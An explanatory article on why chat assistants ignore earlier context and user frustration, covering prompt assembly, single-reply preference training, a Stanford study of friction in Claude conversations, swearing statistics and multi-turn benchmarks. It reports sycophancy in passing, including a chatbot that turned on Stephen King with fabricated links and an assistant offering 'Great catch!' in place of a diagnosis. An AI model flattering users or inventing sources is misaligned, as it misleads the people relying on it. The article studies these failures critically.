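# Chatbots That Miss Context, Tone and Frustration: Causes, Effects and Remedies

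## How a chat turn works and why each request is answered in isolation

A conversational assistant is a program that talks with people in text or speech. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most assistants now run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of writing and are then trained further to give replies people find useful. These assistants answer clear questions well, but they do less well at keeping track of what people normally notice and remember in a conversation, such as that the other person has already explained something, or has asked the same thing twice and is losing patience.

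Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the MIT Media Lab, set out the field of affective computing in her 1997 book of that name, which argued that computers need some ability to recognise and express emotion if they are to deal with people naturally. Much of the early work relied on signals from the face, voice and body, which are absent from a typed chat.

### One formula, five requests

In an invented example, a bookkeeper has a spreadsheet of orders, with dates in column A, regions in column B and amounts in column C. She wants the March total for the northern region, but her formula returns 0. It uses SUMIFS, a function that adds up the amounts meeting a set of conditions. She pastes the formula into a chat assistant, asks for a fix, and mentions that the accounting program exports the dates as text. A week earlier, she had solved the same problem for February in a separate conversation with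 the same assistant.

The assistant thanks her for the clear description and offers a tidier SUMIFS formula, which gives 0. She writes that the total is still 0 and should be around 14,000. The assistant replies "Great catch!" and rewrites the March limits with the DATE function, but the result is still 0. When she writes "Still 0, please fix", it replaces the whole columns with rows 2 to 500. She answers "no. same.", and it replies in the same cheerful tone with a formula that works out the end of March using another function. She spends four minutes trying things in the sheet by hand, sighs, and types "0 AGAIN. did you read what i wrote". The assistant answers "Absolutely!" and gives her its second formula again with the conditions in a different order.

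All of these formulas fail because SUMIFS does not treat text as falling before or after a date, so no row counts as March. Converting the text to real dates first, with the DATEVALUE function, fixes this. A strong model at the end of 2026 would probably see the problem at once, but the same pattern can appear wherever the first answer is wrong and the reason lies earlier in the conversation.

This example helps define several terms. A *turn* is one message from the user or one reply from the assistant. Each 0 is *friction*, any event in a conversation that slows the user's progress toward the goal. By her second message the bookkeeper feels *dissatisfaction*, the judgement that a reply did not meet the need, though her wording is still calm. *Frustration*, the irritation of being blocked from a goal, often after repeated failure, shows clearly by the fourth. A *cue* is any sign of her state,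 such as her increasingly short messages, capitals, sigh, silence and repeated request. When she adds the total she expects, she attempts a *repair*, a move by either side to correct a misunderstanding, but the assistant attempts none. Throughout, the assistant uses *one-shot handling*, answering each message as a complete, separate request with little use of what came before or how she is reacting.

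### What reaches the model

At the first turn, the chat product joins the system prompt and the bookkeeper's message, in that order, into a single block of text. The system prompt is a set of instructions from the company that runs the product. Users usually do not see it, and it may cover tone, forbidden topics or the current date. The model reads the block and writes a reply a fragment of a word at a time, and the product displays the reply and adds it to the transcript.

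When the user sends a second message, the product builds a new block of text from the system prompt, the first message, the first reply and the second message, and the model processes it all from the beginning. By the fifth request, the block holds nine messages after the system prompt, five from the user and four from the assistant. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change between requests, so any continuity in the conversation comes from the transcript.

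Each time a user sends a message, the whole conversation history goes to a fresh instance of the model, according to TBPN's *Chroma co-founder Anton Troynikov on LLM psychosis* (2025), a digest of an interview. Troynikov, co-founder of the database company Chroma, wants products to show users this process and thinks that seeing it would break the illusion of a lasting relationship. The digest is a weak source, but its description matches how developers commonly work with these models, with their software sending the earlier messages along with the new one. Some services store the transcript for the developer, but the model still works from the same text.

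The block doesn't include the bookkeeper's face, her sigh, her four minutes of silence or her spreadsheet. It includes the 0 only because she typed it. A product's makers can choose to supply more, such as a screenshot, a time stamp on each message, access to the cells or notes from earlier conversations. A *transcript-based voice assistant* turns speech into text and passes only the text to the language model, so a sigh is lost. A *voice-native model* takes in the sound directly, so the sigh reaches the model.

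Everything the product sends to the model has to fit in the *context window*, which is the maximum amount of text, audio or images the model can read when it produces a reply. When a conversation outgrows the window, the product cuts the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary. Nine short messages about a formula are far below that limit in a current model.

### Not perceived, not kept, not used

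A cue or an earlier fact can be lost at three points, and each calls for a different repair.

Information is *not perceived* when it never reaches the model. Examples are the sigh, the pause and the sheet itself, where the dates are probably left-aligned, as text is by default in Excel. A colleague looking over her shoulder might have spotted the alignment in seconds.

*Not kept* means that the information reached the model once but was later lost. In the exchange, this happened to last week's solution. The February conversation contained the whole answer, but a new conversation normally starts with an empty transcript, and this product carried nothing over.

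*Not used* means that the information is available but does not shape the reply. Most of the failures in the exchange were of this kind. The block included the remark about text dates at all five requests. Later requests also included the reports of 0, the expected total, the shortening messages and finally the capitals and the direct complaint that nobody had read what she wrote. The replies still stayed cheerful and kept to SUMIFS.

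Anyone who runs such a product can tell these cases apart by printing the exact input sent to the model for the fifth request and searching it for the lost fact. If the sentence about text dates is there, a camera, a longer context window or a memory feature would not have helped.

The common complaint that chatbots forget is therefore misleading. It is roughly right between conversations, unless the product has a memory feature. Within one conversation of ordinary length, the whole transcript is normally there, and the fault often lies in how the chatbot uses it. Earlier remarks can even have too much influence. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Yes boss the AI that always agrees with you is not helping*, describes a chatbot that turned against Stephen King as soon as the user expressed dislike of him, and backed this up with links, some of them fabricated. This is *sycophancy*, agreeing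 with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The post is one person's anecdote, but the user's remark plainly shaped the reply, and for the worse. The bookkeeper's "Great catch!" is a mild case of sycophancy, because the chatbot gave praise instead of a diagnosis.

The transcript may also have made a correct answer less likely. By the fifth request, it contained five failed SUMIFS formulas, her own and four from the assistant, and only one short remark about text. A language model produces text that fits what precedes it, and another SUMIFS formula fits well. This is only a plausible explanation of her case, but researchers have measured a drop in accuracy when a request is spread over several messages.

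Whether a request is clear can depend on the messages before it. An *underspecified request* leaves out information needed to answer it correctly. On its own, "no. same." is severely underspecified, but it is complete when read with her first two messages, because it refers to a known formula, a known wrong result and a known property of the dates. One-shot handling treats each message separately, so the chatbot lacks information that the conversation already contains.

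### The interface waits for its turn

The interface is part of the explanation. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, the AI company's announcement of its own model, reports that commercial general-purpose models take in nothing until the user finishes typing or speaking. While they reply, they receive nothing new until they finish or the user interrupts. If the bookkeeper writes an angry sentence, deletes it and types "no. same." instead, the model receives only the last version. If she shakes her head at the first line of a reply, the remaining lines stay the same.

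Spoken conversation does not solve the problem by itself. Most commercial voice systems use a separate component, a voice activity detector, to decide when the user has stopped talking and the model may begin. Thinking Machines note that the detector is much less intelligent than the model and responds only to sound. In their example, a person asks an assistant with a camera to count push-ups. The assistant may answer "Sure thing!" and then stay silent, because no further sound arrives to start the next turn. These systems also estimate elapsed time poorly, so they get little information from even a long, exasperated pause.

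Thinking Machines draws here on "Grounding in Communication", a 1991 essay by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan. People understand each other better when they can see and handle the same things, when they receive each other's words as they are produced, and when both can send and receive at once. Typed chat offers little of this. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* reports that users adapt by phrasing questions like emails and saving up their thoughts to send in batches.

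Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to present turn-taking as a bottleneck, since its own model perceives continuously. It also names smaller exceptions, such as Moshi, which is *full-duplex*, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Still, anyone can check its description of how turn-taking usually works against the way a chat window behaves.

Training is a more likely explanation than the interface for why the bookkeeper's four typed complaints had so little effect. Letters are turn-based too, yet people can tell when a letter is angry, and the bookkeeper's anger was likewise in the text.

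### One prompt, one reply, one score

After a model has learned to predict text, its makers usually put it through preference training, most famously reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Yes boss the AI that always agrees with you is not helping* traces RLHF to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues and describes its first step, in which people evaluate a set of model outputs and choose among them. For chat models, these outputs are usually alternative replies to the same prompt.

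A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the choices. It takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a number r(x, y). This number is the *reward*, the score that training uses to make some replies more likely than others. A common way to connect the scores to people's choices is

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If y₁ scores one point higher, it predicts that people will choose y₁ about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises this to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these predictions match the choices people made.

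The chat model then trains against the reward model. The goal is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)], where x comes from a collection of prompts and y is the model's reply to x

The E stands for expected value, or average. Training samples a prompt, scores the model's reply, repeats this many times, and shifts the model toward replies that raise the average score. In practice, labs add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point, but the penalty does not change what the score covers.

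The prompt x can contain the whole conversation so far, as it does in the preference data that Anthropic published in 2022, where people chose between two candidates for the next reply in a dialogue. A careful rater can therefore mark a reply down for ignoring something the user said earlier, and the reward model can learn from that. How much a model learns about fifth requests depends on how many of its training prompts contain one, and much preference data consists of a single user message and the candidate replies to it.

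The deeper limitation is that r(x, y) includes nothing that happens after the reply y, such as the user's next message. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the bookkeeper's second request. One gives a neat new formula with a friendly opening. The other asks whether the dates in column A are text and shows how to check. The rater does not have the spreadsheet and may well prefer the reply that looks finished. In the real conversation, that reply leads to three more failed rounds, which are not reflected in the score. Tone has the same problem. "Great catch!" is pleasant enough in one reply, but a rater who sees only that reply can't feel what it is like the fourth time.

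Training that uses automatic checks in place of human raters can also judge each attempt in isolation. In STaR, a method for improving reasoning that Eric Zelikman helped develop at Stanford, the model generates solutions to a problem and learns only from those that reach the correct answer. This suits arithmetic, where an attempt can be right or wrong by itself, but it doesn't include a person who reads the attempt and objects.

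Benchmarks, the standard tests labs use to compare models, reinforce the habit because many of them pose complete, single questions. IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following, gives the model prompts with checkable demands, such as a minimum number of words, and a program checks its one reply. Complete questions suit a test because a question with missing information has no single right answer to grade against. But a model can score very well on them without asking what the user meant or noticing that its last answer failed. In results published by Thinking Machines, OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 at its highest reasoning setting scored 83.2% on a spoken version of IFEval and 48.5% on Audio MultiChallenge, which uses spoken conversations of several turns. The two tests differ in their tasks and scoring, so the gap does not measure lost context, but it is a reason not to treat the IFEval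 score as a measure of conversational ability.

### Zelikman's criticism

Zelikman, who later worked at xAI and then founded humans&, has turned these observations into a general criticism of how labs build assistants. In No Priors' *Humans&* (2025), an October podcast interview, he argues that the field trains models around tasks and pays too little attention to people's goals. According to the episode's summary, models treat each turn of a conversation as an independent game, which leads to sycophancy and a failure to build trust. (The summary misspells his name, so the wording may not be his.) If only the present reply counts, the model is rewarded for agreeing with the user even when that leads to a bad decision the following week.

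The venture capital firm Felicis similarly argues that current rewards train models to pursue the most immediate "right" outcome. But Felicis invested in humans&, so its agreement adds little support, and Zelikman himself was launching a company to sell an alternative.

The criticism fits the formula above quite well as a claim about what training rewards, though it would be false as a claim about what a model receives, since the transcript is normally sent with each new message. It is also too broad in one respect. Labs do train models on long sequences of actions, because they want agents that can write software or do research for hours without help, and the score may arrive only after hundreds of steps. But the person's part in these tasks is still short, since they give the instructions at the start and are largely uninvolved after that. Thinking Machines argue that labs often treat this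 sort of autonomy as the most important capability. They quote one frontier model's documentation, which acknowledges that the benefits were less clear when people worked with the model interactively and that some users found it too slow.

Models seem to get plenty of practice at long tasks but little at long exchanges with someone who reacts. Besides neglect, Zelikman gives a practical reason, which is that data on long interactions between people and AI is hard to collect. The No Priors summary compares this to studying a disease that progresses slowly. A rater can judge a formula in a minute, but finding out whether a user still trusts the assistant after a month takes a month.

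Labs that want to train on whole conversations can avoid the wait by using a *user simulator*, a program, usually a language model, that plays the user in tests or training. The simulator has to react the way real people do. If it patiently explains its problem again after each of five wrong formulas, the model gets no practice with frustrated users like the bookkeeper.

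## What repeated failure does to users

Building a realistic user simulator requires knowing how real people react. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied these reactions in 249,834 conversations with Claude, held on Anthropic's consumer website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Anthropic drew the sample at random from its free and paid plans and left out agent products such as Claude Code.

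The Stanford University researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic ran them through Clio, a tool it built to study usage while keeping individual chats private. Clio uses a language model to answer a fixed list of questions about each conversation, then groups similar answers into clusters. The researchers received each cluster's size and description, along with tables showing how answers to different questions were related.

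### How common friction is

The Stanford team uses friction in the same broad sense as in the bookkeeper's case. The labelling model first marked whether a conversation contained a moment of friction, breakdown, difficulty or misalignment, such as an incorrect output, a misunderstanding, a clarification loop or a failed attempt. If it did, the model described what went wrong, the main cause and what the user did next, and judged whether the friction had been productive.

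The answer was yes for 124,224 conversations, or 49.7%. This is not a failure rate, because a conversation in which Claude asks one useful question and then does the job can count once, just like one with five wrong formulas. The figure measures how common trouble is, but not how often it repeats within a conversation or whether a third failure affects people differently from a first.

The labelling model attributed the problem to the user in 19.4% of the conversations with friction, to Claude in 38.6%, and to both in 42.0%. Nearly all the user-side cases were underspecified requests (18.8%), and the other 0.6% involved users with adversarial aims. The Claude-side cases were mostly limits on what Claude could do (28.5%) and hallucination, the invention of false information (8.3%). In the mixed cases, the user left something out and Claude then misread the request. If all of them followed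 that pattern, missing information played a part in about 61% of the conversations with friction.

That doesn't make users responsible for 61% of the trouble. An assistant can ask about an incomplete request, as a colleague could, and much of the friction in the mixed cases may come from an assistant that guessed instead. The labels are also too coarse to separate information that the model did not perceive, did not keep or did not use. One example cause given to the labelling model, that the AI "lacks context", could mean any of the three. A labelling model that misses the bookkeeper's remark about text dates, as the assistant did, will also probably treat her complete request as incomplete and attribute the failure to her.

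The researchers did little to check the labels. For each question, they labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, by hand and compared their labels with those from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The two sets agreed 56% of the time at first. The researchers then rewrote their instructions until agreement on the same ten conversations reached 100%, which doesn't show how accurate the labels would be on other conversations. Even ten correct labels on new conversations would be weak evidence, since a labeller that is wrong a quarter of the time still gets ten in a row right about 6% of the time.

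The researchers could not check the labels against the Claude conversations either, because they saw only clusters. All the data come from one company's product. The general finding, that friction occurs in a large share of conversations and has causes on both sides, is safer to rely on than the exact figures.

### What people do after a bad reply

In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, the user actively tried to get past it. The most common response was repair, such as correcting Claude's output or giving it more evidence of what they meant, which occurred in 49.7% of these conversations (coincidentally also the overall rate of friction). In another 22.3%, users reworded or repeated the request. They started over in only 0.8%.

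Some repairs supplied information the model had never received. When Claude could not open a link or file, users pasted the text into the chat or uploaded a screenshot.

Other users were more passive. Some dropped the topic without comment and asked about something else. Others sent terse commands or expressed vague dissatisfaction and left Claude to work out what was wrong. The bookkeeper did this after her one attempt at repair, writing "Still 0, please fix".

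The study has no direct measure of whether users got what they came for. The nearest thing is the label *productive*, which means that the user and Claude worked through the difficulty and made progress. Among the broad strategies, disambiguation had the highest share of productive outcomes, at 67.1%. This is when the user probes for a misunderstanding, for example by asking a clarifying question. Repair came next, at 61.8%. Some narrower moves did better still:

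- challenging the model's reasoning (81.5%)
- asking for a simpler output (80.3%)
- correcting a factual error (76.8%)

Rewording worked comparatively badly. When users only changed the language of a request, 19.8% of the conversations ended unproductively, compared with 40.4% when they reformulated a request after an image was removed. The first figure does not imply a success rate of about 80%, because a third label, *mixed*, covers conversations that made some progress but with significant drawbacks.

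The pattern makes sense for a model that already understands ordinary language, because rewording a request often repeats the same information, while a correction adds something new. But the figures don't show that users would do better if they challenged Claude more often. People choose their strategy to fit the problem, so the problem may explain much of the difference. Users who can correct a factual error already know the fact and are probably close to a good answer anyway, while those who can only rephrase may have nothing else to offer or may have reached a limit that no wording would get around.

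The largest gap concerns people who give up. Shao and colleagues could count a restart only when it happened within the same chat thread. If a user closes the tab, opens a new chat or moves to a rival product without complaining first, the transcript can look like a conversation that ended well. The study found that users visibly rejected Claude's output in only 1–2% of conversations at every level of stakes, but that figure is hard to interpret because it misses users who left without comment. The method can't detect users leaving for good, which is probably the response a company would most want to know about.

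### Friction worth keeping

An early question about the text dates would have caused friction by slowing the bookkeeper down by a turn, but it would have spared her the later wrong formulas. An assistant that never caused friction could not ask her anything or tell her that a figure she relied on was wrong.

In the Stanford data, productive friction is concentrated in difficult work. In 33.0% of topics, friction was frequent and a high share of it was productive. These topics contained 40.8% of the consequential or high-stakes tasks, and they included debugging software, developing embedded hardware, designing a brand identity and making music. In such work, users may not know exactly what they want until they have seen a version they dislike.

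Conversation length explains part of this, perhaps a large part. Conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for tasks with no lasting consequences, so they had about twice as many turns in which something could go wrong or be put right.

Research on teams is divided about whether disagreement over the work helps. Shao and colleagues support their reading with research suggesting that it can improve results, especially when the work is creative or out of the ordinary. But when Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart pooled earlier studies in 2003, they found that disagreement about the task went with worse team performance on average. Even without the comparison to teams, there is a case for keeping some friction, because a question that prevents an error is worth a short delay.

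If a lab rewarded a model for having fewer conversations with friction, or a product team made that its target, the easiest way to score well would be for the model to stop asking questions and agree more. That would bring back the sycophancy that single-reply rewards already encourage. A better target would be to reduce friction that leads nowhere, such as a second failure with the same cause as the first.

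### Anger and trust before the current models

The Stanford data show what people do after a bad reply but very little about how they feel. Much of the research on feelings is older and concerns scripted customer-service bots.

The rule-based chatbots described in *The trouble with chatbots* (Waizenegger and Techatassanasoontorn, 2022) failed in a different way from the bookkeeper's assistant. They had narrow knowledge, and a grammatical mistake could cause them to fail. The paper identifies six kinds of exchange, including "accommodating", in which the customer helps the chatbot understand by rephrasing, repeating or clarifying the request. Customers often left these exchanges without the information they needed.

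Their advice to customers was to use keywords and short sentences and to avoid giving too much information at once. This is mostly bad advice for a current language model. In the Stanford results, the users who did well tended to be those who added facts or argued with the reply.

Their other explanation for bad experiences may have held up better. Companies often presented chatbots as too human, so customers expected understanding that the software lacked. Cammy Crolic and three colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Blame the Bot*, published in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2022. They analysed chatbot conversations from an international telecommunications company and ran four experiments comparing chatbots that had human touches, such as a name and an avatar, to plainer ones.

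When customers arrived angry, a humanlike chatbot left them less satisfied, lowered their opinion of the company and made them less willing to buy from it again. It had no such effect on other customers. Crolic and her colleagues argue that a chatbot's human appearance leads people to expect that it can solve the problem, and that angry customers react badly when it can't.

The experiments are firmer evidence than a pattern in chat logs because the researchers controlled how human the chatbot looked. It is less clear whether the result applies to current assistants. The chatbots in the study could do little, and a model that fixes most problems will disappoint fewer people. But fluent writing raises expectations much more than a name and a cartoon face did, so the remaining failures could upset people more. The customers in the study were also angry before the conversation began, whereas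 the bookkeeper was calm until the assistant's replies made her angry. "Absolutely!" probably irritates people in both situations, but the study did not test anger that builds up over several failed replies.

Repeated failure may also reduce users' trust. In experiments published in 2015 as *Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, errors included, were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human. This evidence applies only indirectly to chatbots, since a forecasting model does not hold a conversation, apologise or try again, but it suggests that visible mistakes can reduce trust in a system more than its overall accuracy would justify.

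### Swearing at chatbots

According to the company Searchable, as quoted in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*, 33% of American chatbot users had "sworn at or insulted" ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year. About 19 of every 10,000 words they sent were derogatory. Many news outlets reported the 33% figure in November 2026, and some called it a survey result, but Searchable analysed messages and did not question users. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the sample at 8 million messages sent between September 2025 and September 2026.

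The most detailed account is a Chinese-language article, *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026). It doesn't give the number of users behind its figure that 33% of US users berate chatbots, so it is hard to know how reliable that figure is. The article is more useful on what provoked the hostility. In 52% of the hostile messages, the trigger was an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misread request. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture from the chatbot.

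The Stanford study found a lower rate of rudeness, but it counted conversations, whereas Searchable counted people over a year. Its labelling model classed only 0.9% of conversations as rude, meaning that the user was dismissive, condescending or hostile toward Claude. The largest group, 81.5%, was blunt, with bare requests and no softening. If every conversation had a 0.9% chance of turning rude, someone who had 45 conversations in a year would have about a one-in-three chance of being rude at least once. Real rudeness is surely less evenly spread, and the two analyses define it differently, so this calculation shows only that both figures can be true.

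葉 reports that the chatbot also did worse when users were insulting, solving the problem 24% of the time compared with 35% otherwise. These figures can't establish that rudeness makes answers worse, though 24 Канал presented them as proof. Harder problems produce more failed replies, and failed replies produce more swearing, so the gap could appear even if the insults had no effect. Insults may also take the place of details that would have helped. Separating these explanations would require sending the same complaint with and without the insult. The 35% figure is quoted less but may matter more, since it means about two-thirds of the problems stayed unsolved even when users weren't insulting.

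Tidio, a company that sells chatbots, has run an actual survey. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports that most respondents had sworn at an AI chatbot. That is higher than Searchable's third, but it covers any time in the past and relies on memory. The survey also found that people switch between rudeness and courtesy, often in the same conversation, and that most stay polite even when frustrated. Since November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has barred sustained and needless abuse of Claude but still allows ordinary frustration, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (2026).

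Open hostility is a poor guide to how many users are having trouble. Even if every rude conversation in the Stanford data also contained friction, fewer than 2% of the conversations with friction would be rude. A product team that watched only for swearing would miss nearly all users having trouble, including the bookkeeper, who never swore, so it would need other cues to detect dissatisfaction.

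## Testing whether a model keeps track of a request spread over several messages

A product team can test whether a model combines a new detail with what the user said before, and so catch one cause of dissatisfaction before any user complains. In the Stanford data, missing information played a part in many of the conversations with friction, and users often supplied it in a later message.

The best-known test is in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce. It won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the page for the team's public code (Microsoft, *Lost in Conversation*, 2026).

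### Cutting an instruction into pieces

The test starts from instructions with a known correct answer. In one school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

One test splits a math problem into five messages. In the first, the user asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The others add that he is fighting his sister, makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that responds before the last message will probably answer three hours.

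A language model proposes how to split the problem and rewrites each piece as a casual message. To check that the rewriting has not lost any information, the researchers run the original problem, the pieces joined in one message, and the joined pieces in shuffled order ten times each. If either joined version gets less than 80% of the original's score, they discard the problem. Two researchers also review every remaining set of pieces by hand.

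Each simulated conversation then goes as follows:

1. The user simulator, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, has all the pieces and sends the first one.
2. The model under test replies however it likes. It may have background material, such as a description of a database, but nothing tells it that more details will follow.
3. A second GPT-4o-mini prompt sorts the reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at a full answer. If the reply contains an answer, a program grades it.
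4. If the answer is right, the conversation ends. Otherwise the simulator chooses the remaining piece that fits best, rewords it slightly and sends it. If the model asked a question, the simulator can reply with the piece that answers it.

The conversation also ends when no pieces remain. Its score is that of the model's best answer, so the model gets up to five attempts at the snowball problem.

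The researchers compare three conditions. In the *full* condition the model gets the original instruction in one message, in the *joined* condition it gets all the pieces of the instruction as a list in one message, and in the *split* condition it gets one piece per turn. The model has only one attempt in the full and joined conditions, so the scoring favours the split condition. The joined condition shows whether a drop in performance comes from the new wording or from spreading the request over several turns.

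### Aptitude and unreliability

Models write with some randomness, so the same conversation can go well once and badly the next time. Laban and colleagues therefore ran each instruction ten times per model and condition. From the ten scores, each between 0 and 100, they calculated the average and two other measures:

- *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile, the score that about nine runs in ten do not exceed. It describes a good run.
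- *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile, the gap between a good run and a bad one.

The scores in this table are invented, to illustrate the arithmetic for one instruction:

| Condition | Ten scores, lowest first | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 65, 65, 80, 85, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95, 95 | 85 | 95 | 95 − 65 = 30 |
| Split | 20, 20, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 70, 80, 80 | 52 | 80 | 80 − 20 = 60 |

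When a request is spread over several messages, the average score falls by 39%. Aptitude falls by only 16% while unreliability doubles, so most of the drop comes from bad runs getting much worse.

### How much models lose

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance was on average 39% lower when a request was spread over several messages than when it was given in full at the start, and every model did worse on every task. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. When the request was spread out, good and bad runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

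These are the scores for GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time:

| Task | Full | Joined | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| Writing database queries | 93.6 | 91.7 | 42.3 |
| Writing commands for other software | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| Solving school maths problems | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 |
| Writing captions for tables | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 |
| Summarising about 20 documents | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 |

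The 39% is an average of relative losses, so a fall from 24 to 11 on summaries raises it more than a fall from 94 to 68 on maths. Across all the models, scores in the joined condition were about 95% of the full score, so the casual wording explains little of the loss.

The more capable models were more reliable when they got the whole request in one message, but not when it was split over several. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, declined about as much as the others.

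The finding that aptitude barely falls should be read with care, because answers on four of the six tasks score either 0 or 100. On those tasks, a model that solves an instruction in only two of its ten runs still has an aptitude of 100 on that instruction, and its unreliability is 100 whether it succeeds twice or eight times. Models can therefore still solve most of the split tasks some of the time, but the average score is a better guide to what a user who asks once can expect.

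The loss also depends on the task. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o translate a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, its score did not fall. A new sentence does not change the earlier translation, but a new condition can change an entire database query. The researchers expect the largest losses when the model has to produce something new, the request has several requirements, and each requirement can change the whole answer.

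Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss fell from 39% to 33% in a 2026 retest by Laban's team. The improvement was largest on Python, where some models lost only 10 to 20%. According to the article, the retest compared the split condition with the joined one, so the 39% and 33% figures may have slightly different baselines.

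Progress has been uneven. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran four of the tasks and found that GPT-5.2's score fell from just over 90 to 48.5 when the request was spread over several messages. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini lost less, falling from 86.9 to 53.6.

The most recent comparison, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), appeared in September and covers five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores dropped from the full to the split condition by 0.137 for OpenAI's Luna, 0.164 for Grok, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek and 0.224 for Qwen. The models that scored best in the full condition did not always have the smallest drops. Luna's drop is about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's, which is progress, but none of these tests includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

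### Why models lose track

Laban and colleagues argue that models answer too early. A model that answers "three hours" before it learns about the melting has to change its answer later. On the maths and Python tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.

This comparison is suggestive but isn't an experiment, because the researchers did not control when the model answered. A conversation also stops at the first correct answer, so if the researchers measured progress against the actual length of each conversation, a correct first answer would always count as late, which would exaggerate the difference.

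Answers also grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct Python programs were 27% longer in the split condition than in the full one. This is consistent with a model adding to its old answer without removing the parts based on a wrong guess.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied this reliance on earlier replies in real chats. In one chat, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a data-analysis method, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply from the transcript, the model wrote correct code.

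They call this *context pollution*, in which errors, made-up information or stylistic habits in one reply spread to later ones. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for it and flagged 104 (14.3%), in 59 of 150 conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 had stuck with an earlier approach after the user asked for something else, as the bookkeeper's assistant did with SUMIFS.

A long transcript might cause such errors just by being long. To check this, Huang and colleagues took the replies Haiku had flagged for the three most common kinds of pollution, replaced all the earlier assistant replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Haiku flagged none of the new answers. Length alone is therefore an unlikely cause, but the result is not very surprising, since a model can't repeat an error from a reply that has been removed.

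The researchers also removed the assistant's replies from the split maths problems, and the models regained some of their lost accuracy. An early guess lowers accuracy mostly when it stays in the transcript, so this result fits both explanations.

Liu and colleagues see the problem as a mismatch between what users mean and how models read it. They separate working out the request from carrying it out:

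P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum covers every intent the user might have. The first factor is the chance that the model gives this reply to a user with that intent, and the second is the probability the model assigns to that intent, given the conversation. Models score above 90 on many tasks when the request is clear, so Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the second factor.

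Liu and colleagues give the plausible example of a user who gets a wrong answer and adds another detail without commenting on the answer. The user may mean that the answer is wrong, while the model takes the silence as approval. They add that guessing early is reasonable for a model whose training rewards helpful answers more than repeated questions.

In this test, the transcript contains every piece of the request by the final turn, and models do well when they get the same pieces in one message. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that larger models can't solve the problem because the conversation lacks the necessary information. They also describe a constant loss of about 60% across models, but in the data they reanalysed, models kept roughly 60% of their performance. The smaller losses in the 2026 retest are further evidence against a fixed limit.

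The accounts fit together fairly well. A model guesses because it has been trained to be helpful, nothing in the user's next message clearly rejects the guess, and the guess then shapes later answers. The last step has the best evidence, because researchers have recovered some of the lost accuracy by removing the model's earlier replies.

### Assistants that search documents

Many assistants look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In a conversation, either the search or the model can fail. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026), Handa and Azad applied the split test to 750 questions that each require facts from several documents. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with seven search methods and without search, in 1.5 million simulated conversations.

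They scored answers by how closely the words matched the correct answer. The average score was 11.7% lower in the split condition than in the full one when the search used everything the user had said so far, and 16.3% lower when it used only the latest message. In the first setting, unreliability rose by 47% while aptitude hardly fell. These losses are smaller than the original 39%, but the task and scoring are different, and the models lost 17% on the same questions without any search.

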